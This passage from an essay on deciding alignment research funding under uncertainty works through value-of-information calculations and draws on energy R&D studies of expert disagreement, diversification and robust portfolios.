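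The funder then has to decide whether to pay for the trial of a method that worked in the small experiment. If a success would be worth $15 million to the funder, the trial is worthwhile only if the second transition probability is above one third. Nobody knows that probability, and the estimates of it fall on both sides of one third. At the illustrative value of 0.4, the funder would pay, with an average gain of $1 million. The funder would also pay based on the third expert's average in the table (55%) or a uniform prior updated on two passes, but would refuse based on the first expert's average (25%) or the drug rate (29%).

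The value of information makes the contrast clear. With the earlier Beta(2, 3) distribution for the second gate, there is a 41% chance that the true rate is below one third. Learning the rate first would let the funder avoid those trials, which is worth

$15 million × average of max(0, ⅓ − *p*) = $15 million × 0.052

or about $780,000 for each agenda. For the choice about the small experiment, using Beta(3, 2) for the first gate, learning the true rate is worth only about $600. The two distributions are equally wide, so the width of an estimate is a poor guide to whether it is worth improving.

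The funder can't learn the true rate exactly, but could wait for other agendas to attempt the gate. Waiting for one result would be worth nothing, because even a failure would lower the estimate only to 1/3, where the funder is indifferent between funding and refusing. Two failures would lower it to 2/7, and the funder would then refuse, avoiding an average loss of about $714,000. The chance of two failures is 40%, so waiting for two results is worth about $286,000 for each later agenda, minus the cost of the delay.

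Disagreement between experts can also be a reason to spread funding across several technologies. In the three studies that Anadon and colleagues compared, FEEM's experts expected solar power to benefit most from extra research, Harvard's chose carbon capture and UMass Amherst's chose nuclear power. Anadon and colleagues concluded that governments should fund a broad portfolio and keep their options open. The experts also expected diminishing returns from putting more money into any one technology, which favours spreading it even if they agree. The abstract of the journal version, *Expert Views — and Disagreements — About the Potential of Energy Technology R&D* (2016), only urges caution in choosing technologies.

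*Informed investments in clean energy technologies* (Trancik, Baker and colleagues, 2025) argues that when nobody can quantify the uncertainty reliably, it is often appropriate to diversify fully until more information arrives. In alignment research, diversifying works best if the agendas rest on different assumptions.

Some investments may look good whichever experts are right, so broad diversification is not the only option. In *Low carbon energy R&D portfolios that are robust*, Kanyako, Baker and Anthoff searched for such investments. They combined the same three sets of expert estimates with three models of the damage from climate change, which gave nine combinations that they call beliefs. Three possible levels of funding for each of five technologies gave 243 portfolios. They discarded a portfolio if another one performed better under every belief.

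With a carbon tax of $125 a tonne, 16 portfolios remained. All 16 gave high funding to solar power and to electricity from biomass, so a government could choose those without deciding which experts or model to trust. For nuclear power, the best funding level depended on the damage model. It was high under one model for almost any weighting of the three expert studies, and mostly medium under the other two. Interviewing more nuclear engineers would not have resolved this, because the models differed on climate damage.

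An alignment funder could do the same with several experts' transition probabilities, a borrowed drug rate and two or three priors. The method does not always narrow the choice much. With no climate policy, it left 56 of the 243 portfolios. Someone also has to decide which beliefs are plausible enough to include, and a choice that works under all of those beliefs can still fail if the beliefs share a mistake.
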